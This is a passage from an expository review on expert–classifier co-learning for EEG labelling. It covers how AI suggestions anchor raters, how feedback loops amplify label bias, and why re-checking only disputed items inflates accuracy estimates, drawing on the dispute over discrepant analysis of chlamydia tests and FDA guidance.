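$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of the $n$ models that chose category $c$. $D$ is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they all choose different categories. With six models, a three-to-three split gives 0.39 and an even split between three categories gives 0.61.

HAMLET can flag a label as doubtful only after an expert has given one, but this measure works on items that no expert has seen. The measure will miss any item on which all six models make the same mistake.

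For each of 12 categories, the researchers picked ten messages that at least one model had placed in that category, favouring those that brought in new competing categories. They shuffled the messages and split them between the two experts. Each expert saw their messages in the original conversations, but not the models' answers or the category each message was picked for. They could choose any label and had to write down why.

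The model's prediction is harder to hide from the expert when there are only two categories. An expert who remembers his old label and knows the model disputes it can work out that the model must have predicted the other category. Mixing in undisputed items avoids this because the expert can't tell which labels the model disputes.

Tan and colleagues instead gave the pathologists the detectors' boxes as suggestions on difficult labels. This should save time, but in these cases the pathologist has the least reason to trust a suggestion, and anchoring could do the most damage.

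Another option is to show the reviewer similar past cases, as in HAMLET. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) drew their examples from 10,641 EEG segments with at least 20 votes each. Their full display shows how the voters split, so a reviewer can compare a new segment with a group's judgment instead of his own earlier habits. Some examples lie between two categories, such as seizure and lateralized periodic discharges, and these suit an ambiguous segment better than clear examples of either one. However, the program still picks the examples to explain its own prediction.

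### Changing the label or the definition

Correcting a label settles only that item. If an unclear definition caused the dispute, the same dispute will come up with the next similar item. He et al. therefore used the experts' answers to rewrite the codebook.

One boundary in their materials is between explaining the reason behind a rule and walking a student through its steps. In an invented example, a tutor writes, "Flip the second fraction and multiply, because dividing by a half means counting how many halves fit." Three models call this a procedural explanation, two a conceptual one and one a hint. $D$ is then 0.56, so the message is a good candidate for review. An expert reads the conversation, chooses "conceptual", and writes that the tutor's main point is why the rule works.

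The language model GPT-5.6 Sol then receives the current definition of conceptual explanations, along with every message the experts put in that category and their reasons. Its instructions allow it to add a rule only if an expert's written reason supports it, not just the choice of label. If two experts' reasons imply different rules, the definition has to mention the conflict. In this case, it might add that a message counts as conceptual when its main point is why a rule holds, even if it also names the steps. The message would go in a list of borderline cases that still qualify. The models could then use this guidance the next time a tutor explains a rule in this way.

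This procedure uses the expert's reason to update only the definition of the category he chose, even though the reason is also relevant to procedural explanations. If no expert assigns a message to "procedural", that category's definition doesn't change, and both definitions may still fit the next message.

To compare codebooks, the six models used each one to label 4,032 other messages, which the two experts had already labelled by consensus.

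| Method of revision | Models' agreement with the experts | Time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| None (early codebook) | 53.4% | – |
| Language model alone | 53.1% | – |
| Experts edit the model's draft | 52.0–53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Experts answer the model's questions | 55.2–60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Experts label disputed messages and give reasons | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
| Experts revise it themselves over six months | 57.8% | about 300 hours |

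The ranges cover different versions of the same method, and the 300 hours are the experts' own estimate for the whole project, including labelling. Editing a draft written by the language model achieved almost nothing. The model had no information about which side of a boundary the experts preferred, so its draft relied on guesses, and the experts didn't correct enough of them when they read it.

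The three-hour result relied on more preparation than it seems to, because the same two experts had just spent six months on these categories and drew on what they had learned when they wrote their reasons. Newcomers might have done much worse. The final codebook was also at a disadvantage because people wrote it, while a language model wrote the winning one for other language models to use. The models were scored against the experts' own labels, so 64.9% measures how well the models reproduced the experts' views.

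Changing a definition, unlike changing a single label, can leave earlier labels that no longer fit it. The two experts did not revisit labels they had agreed on, so some of the 4,032 may reflect rules that they later changed. In a co-learning loop, a classifier trained on this mixture would be given similar items with different labels and might flag those labels as errors.

A definition can also take on one rater's habits. In *CALICO*, Yuan, Gu and colleagues (2026) had two trained coders judge how intimate people's messages to AI companions were. The coders agreed on only 35% of the messages. A program then adjusted a language model's instructions to fit one coder's labels. On new messages, the model matched that coder 75% of the time and the other coder 41%. With instructions adjusted to the second coder, it matched the second coder 71% of the time and the first 51%. The test had only 35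 messages, but the differences are large. Clearer instructions alone should have produced similar agreement with both coders. A loop that takes its rules from a single expert will probably write that expert's threshold into the definition, where it affects every later label.

Sometimes the best change is to merge categories. For *Building an Open Source Classifier for the Neonatal EEG Background*, two experts graded 13,200 five-minute stretches of newborns' EEG on a seven-point scale, with a kappa of 0.41. Many disagreements were between the three mildest grades. Merging these raised kappa to 0.60 without anyone changing a judgment, and it made sense because all three grades point to a good recovery. Merging seizures with periodic discharges would also raise agreement, but doctors need to tell them apart.

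### Whether experts learn

Deiss and colleagues hoped that co-learning would improve the expert as well as the classifier. But an expert might label more accurately only while the model's suggestions are on the screen. To show that they have learned, experts have to label new items more accurately without help.

Barnett and colleagues tested how the model's help affected people's accuracy. Eight medical professionals who were not EEG experts, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties, classified the same 100 segments twice, two weeks apart. Some, chosen at random, had the model's help only in the first session, and the others had it only in the second. The help consisted of the model's probabilities and a similar past case. Average accuracy was 47% without help and 71% with it, and all eight did better with help.

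Agreement between pairs of users also rose, from 47% to 62%. Better understanding of the patterns could explain this, but so could following the same suggestions. The researchers had also chosen segments on which experts largely agreed. The study therefore shows that the model can bring non-experts closer to the expert consensus on fairly clear cases, which is a different task from an expert reviewing his own disputed labels.

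The design could have shown a lasting effect, because people who had help first worked alone two weeks later, and their unaided scores could be compared with those of people who had not yet used the model. The main text does not report this comparison. With so few people and the same 100 segments in both sessions, it would be hard to separate learning from chance or memory. Participants' own impressions are weak evidence, but all seven survey respondents felt that they had improved after the session with the model, and three felt so after the session without it. One of He and colleagues' experts similarly wrote that their understanding of the categories had grown during the work.

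People get better at reading EEG with practice. *On-demand EEG education through competition* analysed 901 users of an app that teaches people to recognize epileptic discharges between seizures. Most of the users did not read EEGs regularly. Users' accuracy rose by an average of 13% over 1,000 questions and ended at 81%. Only one person answered enough questions to have seen the same discharge twice, so remembering individual examples can't explain the gain. The figures cover accuracy during practice and don't show how much of the gain lasted.

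*Effect of Training on Visual Identification of High Frequency Oscillations* has the closest design for experts. Nineteen epilepsy specialists marked very fast bursts of brain activity, saw how their answers compared with those of their peers, and then marked new recordings. The plan also included three later rounds without feedback and a long-term follow-up, but the paper covers the study only up to the first round after feedback. Because the feedback was a comparison with peers, even a lasting change would show only that specialists can come to agree more with their peers.

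Lasting improvement can be measured. *E-Learning for Pediatric Emergency Department Staff in Point-of-Care Electroencephalogram Interpretation* compared staff who completed an online course with a control group three months later. After adjustment for prior knowledge, those who had completed the course had about nine times the odds of a higher score. The estimate is very uncertain (95% interval 2 to 38), and people who finish a course may be more motivated than those who don't. The learners were also beginners taking lessons, whereas experts in a co-learning loop already know the patterns. None of these studies tested experts before they received a model's feedback and then again on new items after the feedback was withdrawn.

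## How rater and model can reinforce each other's errors

An expert who learns from a model's suggestions may pick up its mistakes, and the model then learns them again from the expert's revised labels. This can be hard to notice because the labels become more consistent even as they become less accurate.

Suppose that 100 stretches of EEG look much alike and are all periodic discharges, but experts mislabel 60 of them as seizures. A classifier that can't tell the stretches apart learns the majority label and predicts "seizure" for all 100, so its predictions differ from only the 40 correct labels. The experts review those 40 and accept the classifier's label for 90% of them, roughly the rate in HAMLET. This changes 36 correct labels to wrong ones, leaving only 4 of the 100 correct.

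Now suppose another 100 stretches have the same mix of labels but really are all seizures. The classifier makes the same predictions and the experts accept the same number of suggestions, but this time the 36 changes are all corrections.

| | All 100 are discharges | All 100 are seizures |
|---|---|---|
| "Seizure" labels at the start | 60 | 60 |
| Labels that the classifier disputes | 40 | 40 |
| Suggestions that the experts accept | 36 | 36 |
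| "Seizure" labels afterwards | 96 | 96 |
| Chance that two labels agree | 52% → 92% | 52% → 92% |
| Correct labels | 40% → 4% | 60% → 96% |

The chance that two labels agree rises from 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 at the start to 0.04² + 0.96² = 0.92 after the labels are revised. Only the last row differs between the two cases, and nobody inside the loop can observe it. Dawid and Skene's method would not help, because it has to assume that experts do better than chance. From the revised labels, it would estimate the experts' accuracy at 96% in both cases.

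If a share $q$ of the labels is correct and the experts accept a share $a$ of the suggestions, one round changes the correct share to

$$q' = \begin{cases} q\,(1-a) & \text{if } q < \tfrac12 \\ 1-(1-q)(1-a) & \text{if } q > \tfrac12 \end{cases}$$

A second round at the same acceptance rate would leave 0.4% of the labels correct in the bad case and 99.6% in the good one. More sceptical experts slow the process but may not stop it. If they accept only 30% of the suggestions, the correct share in the bad case falls from 40% to 28% after one round and to about 7% after five. This assumes that experts may later accept a suggestion they once refused. If they always refuse it again, the share stays at 28%.

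The loop can make labels more accurate for most kinds of item in a dataset while making them less accurate for a few. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common kinds, and experts are right 60% of the time on seven of them and 40% of the time on the other three. One round of the loop raises the overall share of correct labels from 54% to 68%, but leaves nearly every label on those three kinds wrong. Mostly mislabeled kinds do occur in real datasets, such as the "image not available" pages in RVL-CDIP.

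As in the earlier example of random flips, a rule that flags only predictions above 0.90 would not flag these stretches, which in this case gives some protection. But HAMLET has no fixed cut-off, so the experts will get to the borderline items once they have dealt with the clear mistakes at the top of the list. An overconfident classifier would put the borderline items near the top from the start.

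### When two learners can help each other

HAMLET adapts co-training, a method in which two models label examples for each other. *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) gives a condition under which this helps. Its example is sorting university web pages, which a program can describe either by the words on the page or by the words in links to it. The paper assumes that either description, or "view", would be enough to classify a page correctly, given enough labelled examples.

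Each view has its own model, one for the text of links and one for the text of pages. A link with the text "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty member's home page, so the link model can add that page to the text model's training set. The text model may then learn that such pages often contain the phrase "research interests" and use this to find new examples for the link model.

The condition is that the views are independent given the correct label:

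$$P(x_1 \mid x_2) = P(x_1 \mid f_2(x_2))$$

Here $x_1$ is the text of the page, $x_2$ is the wording of the links, and $f_2(x_2)$ is the correct label. Once we know the label, the links give no further information about the text. Among pages with the same label, the link model's mistakes are therefore unrelated to the text, so they act as random errors that the text model can average out.

Blum and Mitchell prove that under this condition, if the categories can be learned from labels with random errors, co-training can start from a predictor only slightly better than guessing and reach any desired accuracy using only unlabelled examples. They say the strength of this result is a reason to doubt that real web pages meet the condition. They also describe the opposite extreme, where the two views are always identical and the unlabelled examples may not help.

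In co-learning, the expert and the classifier look at the same EEG signal, and the classifier learned what to look for from the expert's labels. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. If an expert and a model choose between two labels and are each right on 80% of items, with independent errors, they agree on 68% of items and are right on 94% of those.

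Suppose a model learns from this expert, who makes 20 errors per 100 items, 5 random and 15 systematic, and that the model corrects the random errors but repeats the systematic ones. The model is then right on 85% of the items and agrees with the expert on 95%, but only 84% of the labels they agree on are correct. If the expert accepts the model's five corrections, each one improves his labels. The two then agree on every item, and the 15 systematic errors remain.

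Experts may not account for the overlap between a model's information and their own. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists treated AI predictions as statistically independent of their own information. A radiologist who does this will be too confident when the AI agrees with him. The radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight, and seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. So we should not expect a 90% acceptance rate from every group of experts.

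### How far suggestions move people

The effect of a model's suggestions on raters is easiest to measure against a group that sees none. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 online workers to label quotes from recorded community conversations. The main set had 200 quotes about health and vaccination in New York, and the workers chose from 20 themes, such as "family & friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by a language model, either listed below the quote or already highlighted on the answer form. Five people labelled each quote in each version of the task.

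The table shows how many of GPT-4's labels the human group also gave, depending on how many of the five people had to choose a label for it to count.

| Votes needed | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

These labels can also make a model look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues calculated GPT-4's F1 score using the majority vote as the answer key. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are in the key with the share of the key's labels that the model found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided group and 0.79 against the people who had seen its suggestions in the text. The score for Llama, another language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

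The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude from the data. The unaided group found 4 quotes in which people based their vaccination decision on data, while the group that saw suggestions found 19. That group also felt more confident in its answers but was no faster.

The themes are open to interpretation, so this experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels better or worse. That requires a task with known answers. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the errors. Each worker checked ten figures. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong.

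People checking AI suggestions can accept a wrong one (under-correction) or reject a right one (over-correction). Workers who were favourable to AI under-corrected more, while sceptical workers over-corrected more but were more accurate overall. Neither a bonus for accuracy nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so it shows what makes people better or worse at checking but not how many errors the suggestions caused.

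The workers caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that they couldn't recognize without applying the definitions in the instructions. If experts show the same pattern, human review will be weakest on the borderline items, where co-learning depends on it most.

Workers also rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection required them to enter the right figure. They under-corrected more and over-corrected less, and their overall accuracy barely differed from that of the other workers (68% compared with 66%). A co-learning screen could have a similar effect if accepting the model's label takes one click and keeping the old one requires a written reason. Asking for a reason in both cases would be safer. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether suggestions are right and another group correct the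 wrong ones.

Professional training doesn't remove the problem. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers each reviewed a piece of student work with an incorrect suggested score of 5 out of 10. The fair score was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, and the teachers could work this out from a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested score to a colleague or to an AI system.

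When the suggested score was too harsh, the teachers' own scores were on average about 1.4 points away from the fair score if the suggestion came from a colleague, and 0.3 points further away if it came from an AI, so they were more likely to correct a harsh AI too little. When the suggestion was too lenient, their scores were on average 1.9 points away for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that a co-learning project should measure mistakes in each direction separately. For example, experts might be good at catching a model's false seizure labels but bad at catching real seizures that it labels harmless.

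People can also rely on an AI too little and too much in the same task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment gave AI predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Yet they also made less effort when the AI was confident. This is a concern for co-learning, whose selection rules favour confident predictions.

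Unlike most of these participants, an expert in co-learning reviews an item that he or a colleague has already labelled differently from the suggestion. Seeing that earlier label may partly offset the suggestion's influence. None of these experiments tested that situation, so they show that anchoring is a real risk but not how large it is in seizure labelling.

### What happens when the loop repeats

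In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) followed a bias from people to a model and back to other people. Fifty participants each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. When trained on correct labels instead, the same network was 96% accurate and had almost no bias.

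The network exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on three sets of labels, each with 53% of its labels "more sad".

| Accuracy of the training labels | "More sad" in the labels | "More sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 53% | 53% |
| 63% (the participants' answers) | 53% | 65% |
| 50% (random) | 53% | 100% |

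With random labels, the faces don't predict the label, so the network can do no better than always choosing the more common answer. With the participants' labels, it can learn something from the faces, but in many unclear cases it still chooses the answer that is slightly more common. The classifier in the EEG example turned 60% into 100% in the same way. Random error in the labels can therefore do harm when there is also a small systematic error, because a model can average out the random part and amplify the systematic part.

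Another 50 people then did the task with this network. On each of 300 trials they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. They switched on 33% of the trials where the network disagreed with them. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's changed over time. Before working with the network, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. With the network, their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last.

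A comparison group saw other human participants' answers instead. They switched on only 11% of disagreements, and their first answers did not drift. Part of the difference came from who people believed had given the answers. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, participants switched on 17% of disagreements and their first answers drifted less. But hiding the source may not always help. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people adopted most of GPT-4's suggestions whether or not the screen said they came from an AI.

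People can also become more accurate this way. In a second task, participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. After working with an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they again answered first. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage made their estimates drift upwards. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured influence was about the same. This supports Deiss and colleagues' hope that experts can learn from a model, but it also means that experts can't reliably tell whether they have picked up its bias.

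The participants made quick judgments and had no special training, so an EEG expert with years of experience may be harder to sway. The researchers also ran the loop only once, without training a new network on the answers of the people who had drifted. The experiment therefore shows each step of the loop but not how far the bias would grow with repetition.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies models that are retrained on data containing their own earlier outputs. Retraining can make a model both more useful and more biased, much as the loop with ten kinds of item raised overall accuracy while ruining three of them. In experiments on images and text, models tended to be more stable if they gave each answer about as often as it occurs in the training data, as if they were sampling from that data.

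In the EEG example, if the classifier suggested "seizure" for a random 60% of the stretches and "discharges" for the other 40%, the experts' changes in the two directions would cancel out on average. The share of "seizure" labels would stay at 60%, so the loop would no longer do harm. It wouldn't help either, because only 60% of the stretches that really are seizures would still be labeled correctly.

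Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, describe the general problem for a firm, such as a healthcare company whose model suggests diagnoses to doctors. The company retrains the model on the doctors' final diagnoses because it can't afford to establish the true ones. Let $u_t$ be the quality of the model in round $t$, and let $\Delta(u_t)$ be the quality of the decisions that people make with its help. If the next model learns to reproduce those decisions exactly, then

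$$u_{t+1} = \Delta(u_t)$$

Quality rises when people improve on the model's answers ($\Delta(u) > u$) and falls when they make them worse ($\Delta(u) < u$). It stops changing at a stable point, where $\Delta(u) = u$. There can be several stable points, some much better than others, and which one the loop reaches may depend on the quality of the first model. The company sees only how well the model matches the doctors, so it can't tell whether quality is rising or falling, or how good the stable point is.

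To estimate $\Delta$ for one task, Sühr and colleagues recruited 1,408 people to solve knapsack problems. Each problem listed 18 items with weights and values, and participants had to choose the most valuable set without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best solution, so the researchers could score every answer as a percentage of the highest possible value. Participants saw either no suggestions or suggestions from one of six models, whose average scores ranged from 72% to 92%.

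People with the weakest model scored 89.4%, far above the model's own 72% but slightly below the 90.9% of people who worked alone. People with the best model scored 92.6%, which was not clearly better than the model's own 92.0%. If these results carried over to a real loop, a firm could start with the 72% model, train the next one on decisions that score 89%, and eventually level off at about 92%, only about one percentage point better than people working without a model.

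The researchers did not run the loop, however. They trained all six models on optimal solutions instead of people's answers, and inferred what repeated retraining would do. The task was also unusually favourable, because the screen showed the value of both the participant's selection and the model's. Even so, people sometimes submitted a worse solution than the model had suggested. An EEG expert has no such score to compare, so the improvement inferred from this experiment is weak evidence that a seizure-labelling loop would also improve.

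### Keeping some evidence outside the loop

Recording an expert's label before he sees the model's prediction prevents that prediction from influencing the label. In the experiment with faces, people switched to the network's answer in 33% of disagreements. Using only their first answers would have removed those switches, but not the drift in the first answers. An expert who has worked with a model for months may therefore give labels that look independent but aren't. A team could check for this by mixing in items he labelled before he started using the model and seeing whether his answers have moved towards its predictions.

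Blind relabelling also fails to protect the correct labels if only disputed items go back to the experts. Suppose the experts judge the 40 disputed discharges again without seeing the prediction, and are right 40% of the time, as before. They get 16 right and 24 wrong, so the number of correct labels falls from 40 to 16 even without anchoring, because the 60 wrong labels are not judged again. If the experts judged all 100 stretches again, about 40 labels would still be correct. The hidden-prediction designs described earlier therefore work best when some of the items sent back are undisputed.

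A separate group of raters who never see the model's output can reveal when agreement comes from feedback between raters and model. Without their unaided group, Schroeder and colleagues could not have known that GPT-4's score of 0.79 depended on its own suggestions. They could not have detected this from agreement among the assisted raters, since people who see the same suggestions tend to agree more. A second model is a poor substitute for the unaided group because models can share errors. GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched the unaided people.

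In the EEG example, an independent group would still call 60 of the 100 stretches seizures, while the loop now labels 96 as seizures. The difference shows that the experts' new consensus came from the loop, but not whether it is right, because the independent group would give the same answers even if the stretches really were seizures. A frozen test set, whose labels are fixed before the loop starts and never revised with the model's help, has the same limitation.

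| Comparison after one round | All 100 are discharges | All 100 are seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier and the revised labels | 96% | 96% |
| Classifier and the frozen labels | 60% | 60% |
| Independent raters and the revised labels | 59% | 59% |
| Classifier and the hidden labels | 0% | 100% |

The frozen labels prevent the classifier's score from rising to 96% just because the experts adopted its answers. But only evidence about the hidden labels can distinguish the two cases. Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts confirm diagnoses or following up with patients to see whether the first diagnosis was right. Follow-up is the stronger check where possible, because outside experts with similar training may make the same mistake.

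A few items with reliable outside evidence would be enough to check the classifier in this example, since it would get all of them right or all of them wrong. Such evidence is hard to find for intensive care EEG, and recordings from epilepsy monitoring units may contain few of the borderline patterns that cause trouble in intensive care. Any outside labels a team obtains have to stay out of the training data and the experts' feedback to remain an independent check.

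## Why re-checking only the disagreements inflates the score

A team without outside evidence may have the experts settle the items on which the model and the labels differ, then rescore the model on the corrected labels. Researchers who evaluate medical tests have long done the same, and call it discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis. They run a new test and an imperfect reference test on every patient, use a third test (the resolver) wherever the first two disagree, and recalculate the new test's accuracy. Where the first two tests agree, the researchers assume both are right.

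### A worked example

Suppose an expert and a classifier each sort the same 1,000 stretches of EEG into "seizure" and "no seizure". Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| | Expert's label right | Expert's label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 640 | 160 |
| Classifier wrong | 160 | 40 |

They agree on 680 stretches, including the 40 that both got wrong, so the classifier's measured accuracy is 68%, well below its true accuracy. A reviewer now settles the 320 disagreements. If the two agree on a share $A$ of the items and the reviewer sides with the classifier on a share $r$ of the rest, the new score is

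$$A + (1-A)\,r$$

This can't be lower than $A$, so the classifier's score never falls, whoever does the reviewing.

| Reviewer of the 320 disputed stretches | Classifier's score | Revised labels that are correct | Classifier's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| Always right | 84% | 96% | 80% |
| Flips a coin | 84% | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts the classifier's answer 92% of the time, right or wrong | 97% | 80% | 80% |

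A perfect reviewer sides with the classifier in the 160 disputes where it is right, but the score still counts the 40 shared errors as correct because nobody re-checked them. Settling the disputes by coin flip also gives the classifier 160 of them, so we can't tell from the score whether the reviewer knows anything about EEG. The last reviewer accepts suggestions about as often as HAMLET's expert did, which raises the score to 97% without improving the labels.

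With a perfect reviewer, the inflation equals the share of items that both the expert and the classifier got wrong. This was only 4% in the example because their errors were independent, but a classifier trained on the expert's labels will share more of his mistakes. If the expert had also made 150 of the classifier's 200 errors, the two would agree on 90% of the stretches, and a perfect review would raise the score to 95% while the true accuracy stayed at 80%. The same mechanism produced most of HAMLET's gain on re-evaluated test stretches.

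### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Discrepant resolution became popular because it addressed a real problem. In the 1990s, laboratories were replacing cell culture with more sensitive tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection. Culture rarely gives a false alarm but misses some infections, so many of the new tests' apparent false alarms were real infections, and counting them as errors would have understated the new tests' accuracy.

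*Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* (Alonzo and Pepe, 1998) traces the practice back to at least 1984 and works through data from 324 patients at clinics in China and Taiwan. Its main measure is sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive. The new test, an immunoassay, found 20 of the 23 infections that culture had found, or 87.0%. PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA, then settled the ten disagreements. It confirmed four of the immunoassay's seven extra positives and rejected one of the three culture positives that the immunoassay had missed. This raised the immunoassay's measured sensitivity to 24 out of 26, or 92.3%.

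The 294 patients who had tested negative on both tests also had PCR results, and two were positive. Alonzo and Pepe propose counting a patient as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, whatever the new test shows. By this standard, the immunoassay found 24 of 29 infections, or 82.8%. If PCR had found nine infections among the 294 instead of two, the figure would have been 66.7%. The patients left out of discrepant resolution are usually by far the largest group, so even a low error rate among them can change the result a lot.

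Hadgu (1996) started the dispute in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* by pointing out that the estimates are too high even when the resolver is perfect. Lipman and Astles (1998) found in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* that the bias is usually upward and varies predictably with the accuracy of the tests. Alonzo and Pepe also object in principle, because the new test's own results help determine the standard used to judge it.

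Defenders of the method could reply that the uncorrected score is biased too, usually downward. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical test whose 98% sensitivity would appear to be 67.1% because of errors in the reference. They show that either the corrected or the uncorrected estimate can be closer to the true value, depending on how the reference's errors are distributed.

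Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, compared the bias from discrepant analysis with the bias from using culture alone as the reference, under conditions typical of DNA-based chlamydia tests. For specificity, the share of uninfected people who test negative, discrepant analysis had a small bias, generally less than that of culture alone. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly lower.

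Green and colleagues considered the version that retests only patients who are positive on the new test and negative on culture. Suppose that 50 of 1,050 patients are infected, that culture finds 40 of them and the new test 45, and that their misses are independent. If neither test gives false positives, the new test finds 36 of culture's 40 infections, and retesting confirms nine more. The estimated sensitivity is 45 out of 49, or 92%, close to the true 90%. Now suppose culture is falsely positive for ten of the 1,000 uninfected patients. The new test is correctly negative for these ten, but nobody retests them, so they count as missed infections. The estimate drops to 45 out of 59, or 76%, compared with 72% if culture alone were the reference and nobody were retested.

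The defence therefore relies on a reference whose errors are almost all in one direction. Culture comes close to this, but EEG experts err in both directions. The resolver was also a separate laboratory test, which matters because Alonzo and Pepe are most concerned about resolvers whose errors resemble those of the new test. An expert who has just seen the classifier's suggestion may well be such a resolver.

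### The regulator's advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, asked its advisory panels about the problem in February 1998. The FDA's 2003 draft *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* advised companies not to present results revised by re-checking only the disagreements. It found no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from such results, even if every re-check is correct.

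According to the draft, a perfect reviewer of the disagreements can show which of two tests is right more often, but not by how much. This seems too pessimistic for overall accuracy. Where two tests agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference in their accuracy comes entirely from the disagreements. Suppose the classifier and the expert disagree on 320 of 1,000 items, and a perfect reviewer sides with the classifier on 200 and with the expert on 120. The classifier is then right on 80 more items, so its accuracy is 8 percentage points higher. A reliable reviewer can therefore show whether a classifier is more accurate than its labels by checking only the disagreements, but can't show how accurate either one is.

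The FDA's final guidance (2007), which is not legally binding, recommends applying the best available standard either to a random subset of all patients, or to every disagreement plus a random sample of the agreements. If experts have to construct a standard, they should work independently of the new test's results, ideally before the study collects any specimens. Without such a standard, a company should report "agreement" and avoid the terms sensitivity and specificity.

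Discrepant resolution still has some support. In *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) compared it algebraically with several alternatives and were surprised to find it preferable in some scenarios. But *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review by Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), reports that it is typically not recommended and calls for more research on whether adding a sample of agreed cases removes enough of the bias.

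Laboratories still use the simple version. *A retrospective evaluation of the Euroarray STI-11 multiplex system* (2023) describes a third test on 52 specimens where a new test and the reference disagreed. The third test agreed with the new test in 34 cases, compared with about 26 expected from a coin flip.

### Sampling the agreed items

To correct the score, a team can send reviewers a random sample of the agreed items along with the disputed ones, shuffled together and without the labels or predictions. Bringing the results together requires weights, because the team will usually review a larger share of the disputed items. If $N_h$ of the $N$ items are in group $h$ (agreed or disputed), and the classifier is right on a share $\hat\theta_h$ of those reviewed, its estimated accuracy is

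$$\hat\theta = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat\theta_h$$

In the worked example, suppose a perfect reviewer checks 100 of the 680 agreed stretches and 100 of the 320 disputed ones. He should find the classifier right on about 94 of the agreed stretches and 50 of the disputed ones. The weighted estimate is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.50, or 80%, which is correct. Pooling the 200 stretches would give 72%, because disputed stretches are over-represented. The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 5 for 200 stretches chosen entirely at random.

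Hawkins and colleagues give formulas for the margins of error and an example with 3,000 specimens. The new test is positive on 1,800 of the 2,000 that are positive on the reference test, an apparent sensitivity of 90%. A perfect resolver tests 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results, and weighting its findings gives a sensitivity of 95.6%, plus or minus 1.4 points. This takes 800 resolver tests, compared with about 1,450 for the same precision if patients were chosen at random. Their figures imply that resolving only the disagreements would have given an estimate of 98.6%. Here the inflated estimate happens to be closer to the truth than the uncorrected one, but we couldn't know that without testing specimens on which the two tests agreed.

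Reviewing too few agreed items makes the estimate imprecise. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) studied a similar problem with language models, grouping answers by the model's stated confidence. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on a large multiple-choice test with a known answer key. With 200 checked answers, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when each group got the same number of checks, and 2.5 points when checks were proportional to group size. Most answers were in a few large groups, so equal allocation put too many checks in small ones. The researchers also warn that checking mainly low-confidence answers under-represents the model's confident mistakes. The same happened with ImageNet, where most label problems were in images the classifier had not flagged.

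A frozen test set also prevents inflation, but errors in its labels make real progress look smaller. In the worked example, a classifier that improves from 80% to 90% true accuracy would rise only from 68% to 74% on the frozen labels. A team can avoid both problems by auditing a sample of the frozen set and using the verdicts only to estimate accuracy, not to overwrite labels. If the verdicts stay out of training, the team can reuse the audited items, with their original weights, to score later versions of the classifier.

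### An audit of parasite images

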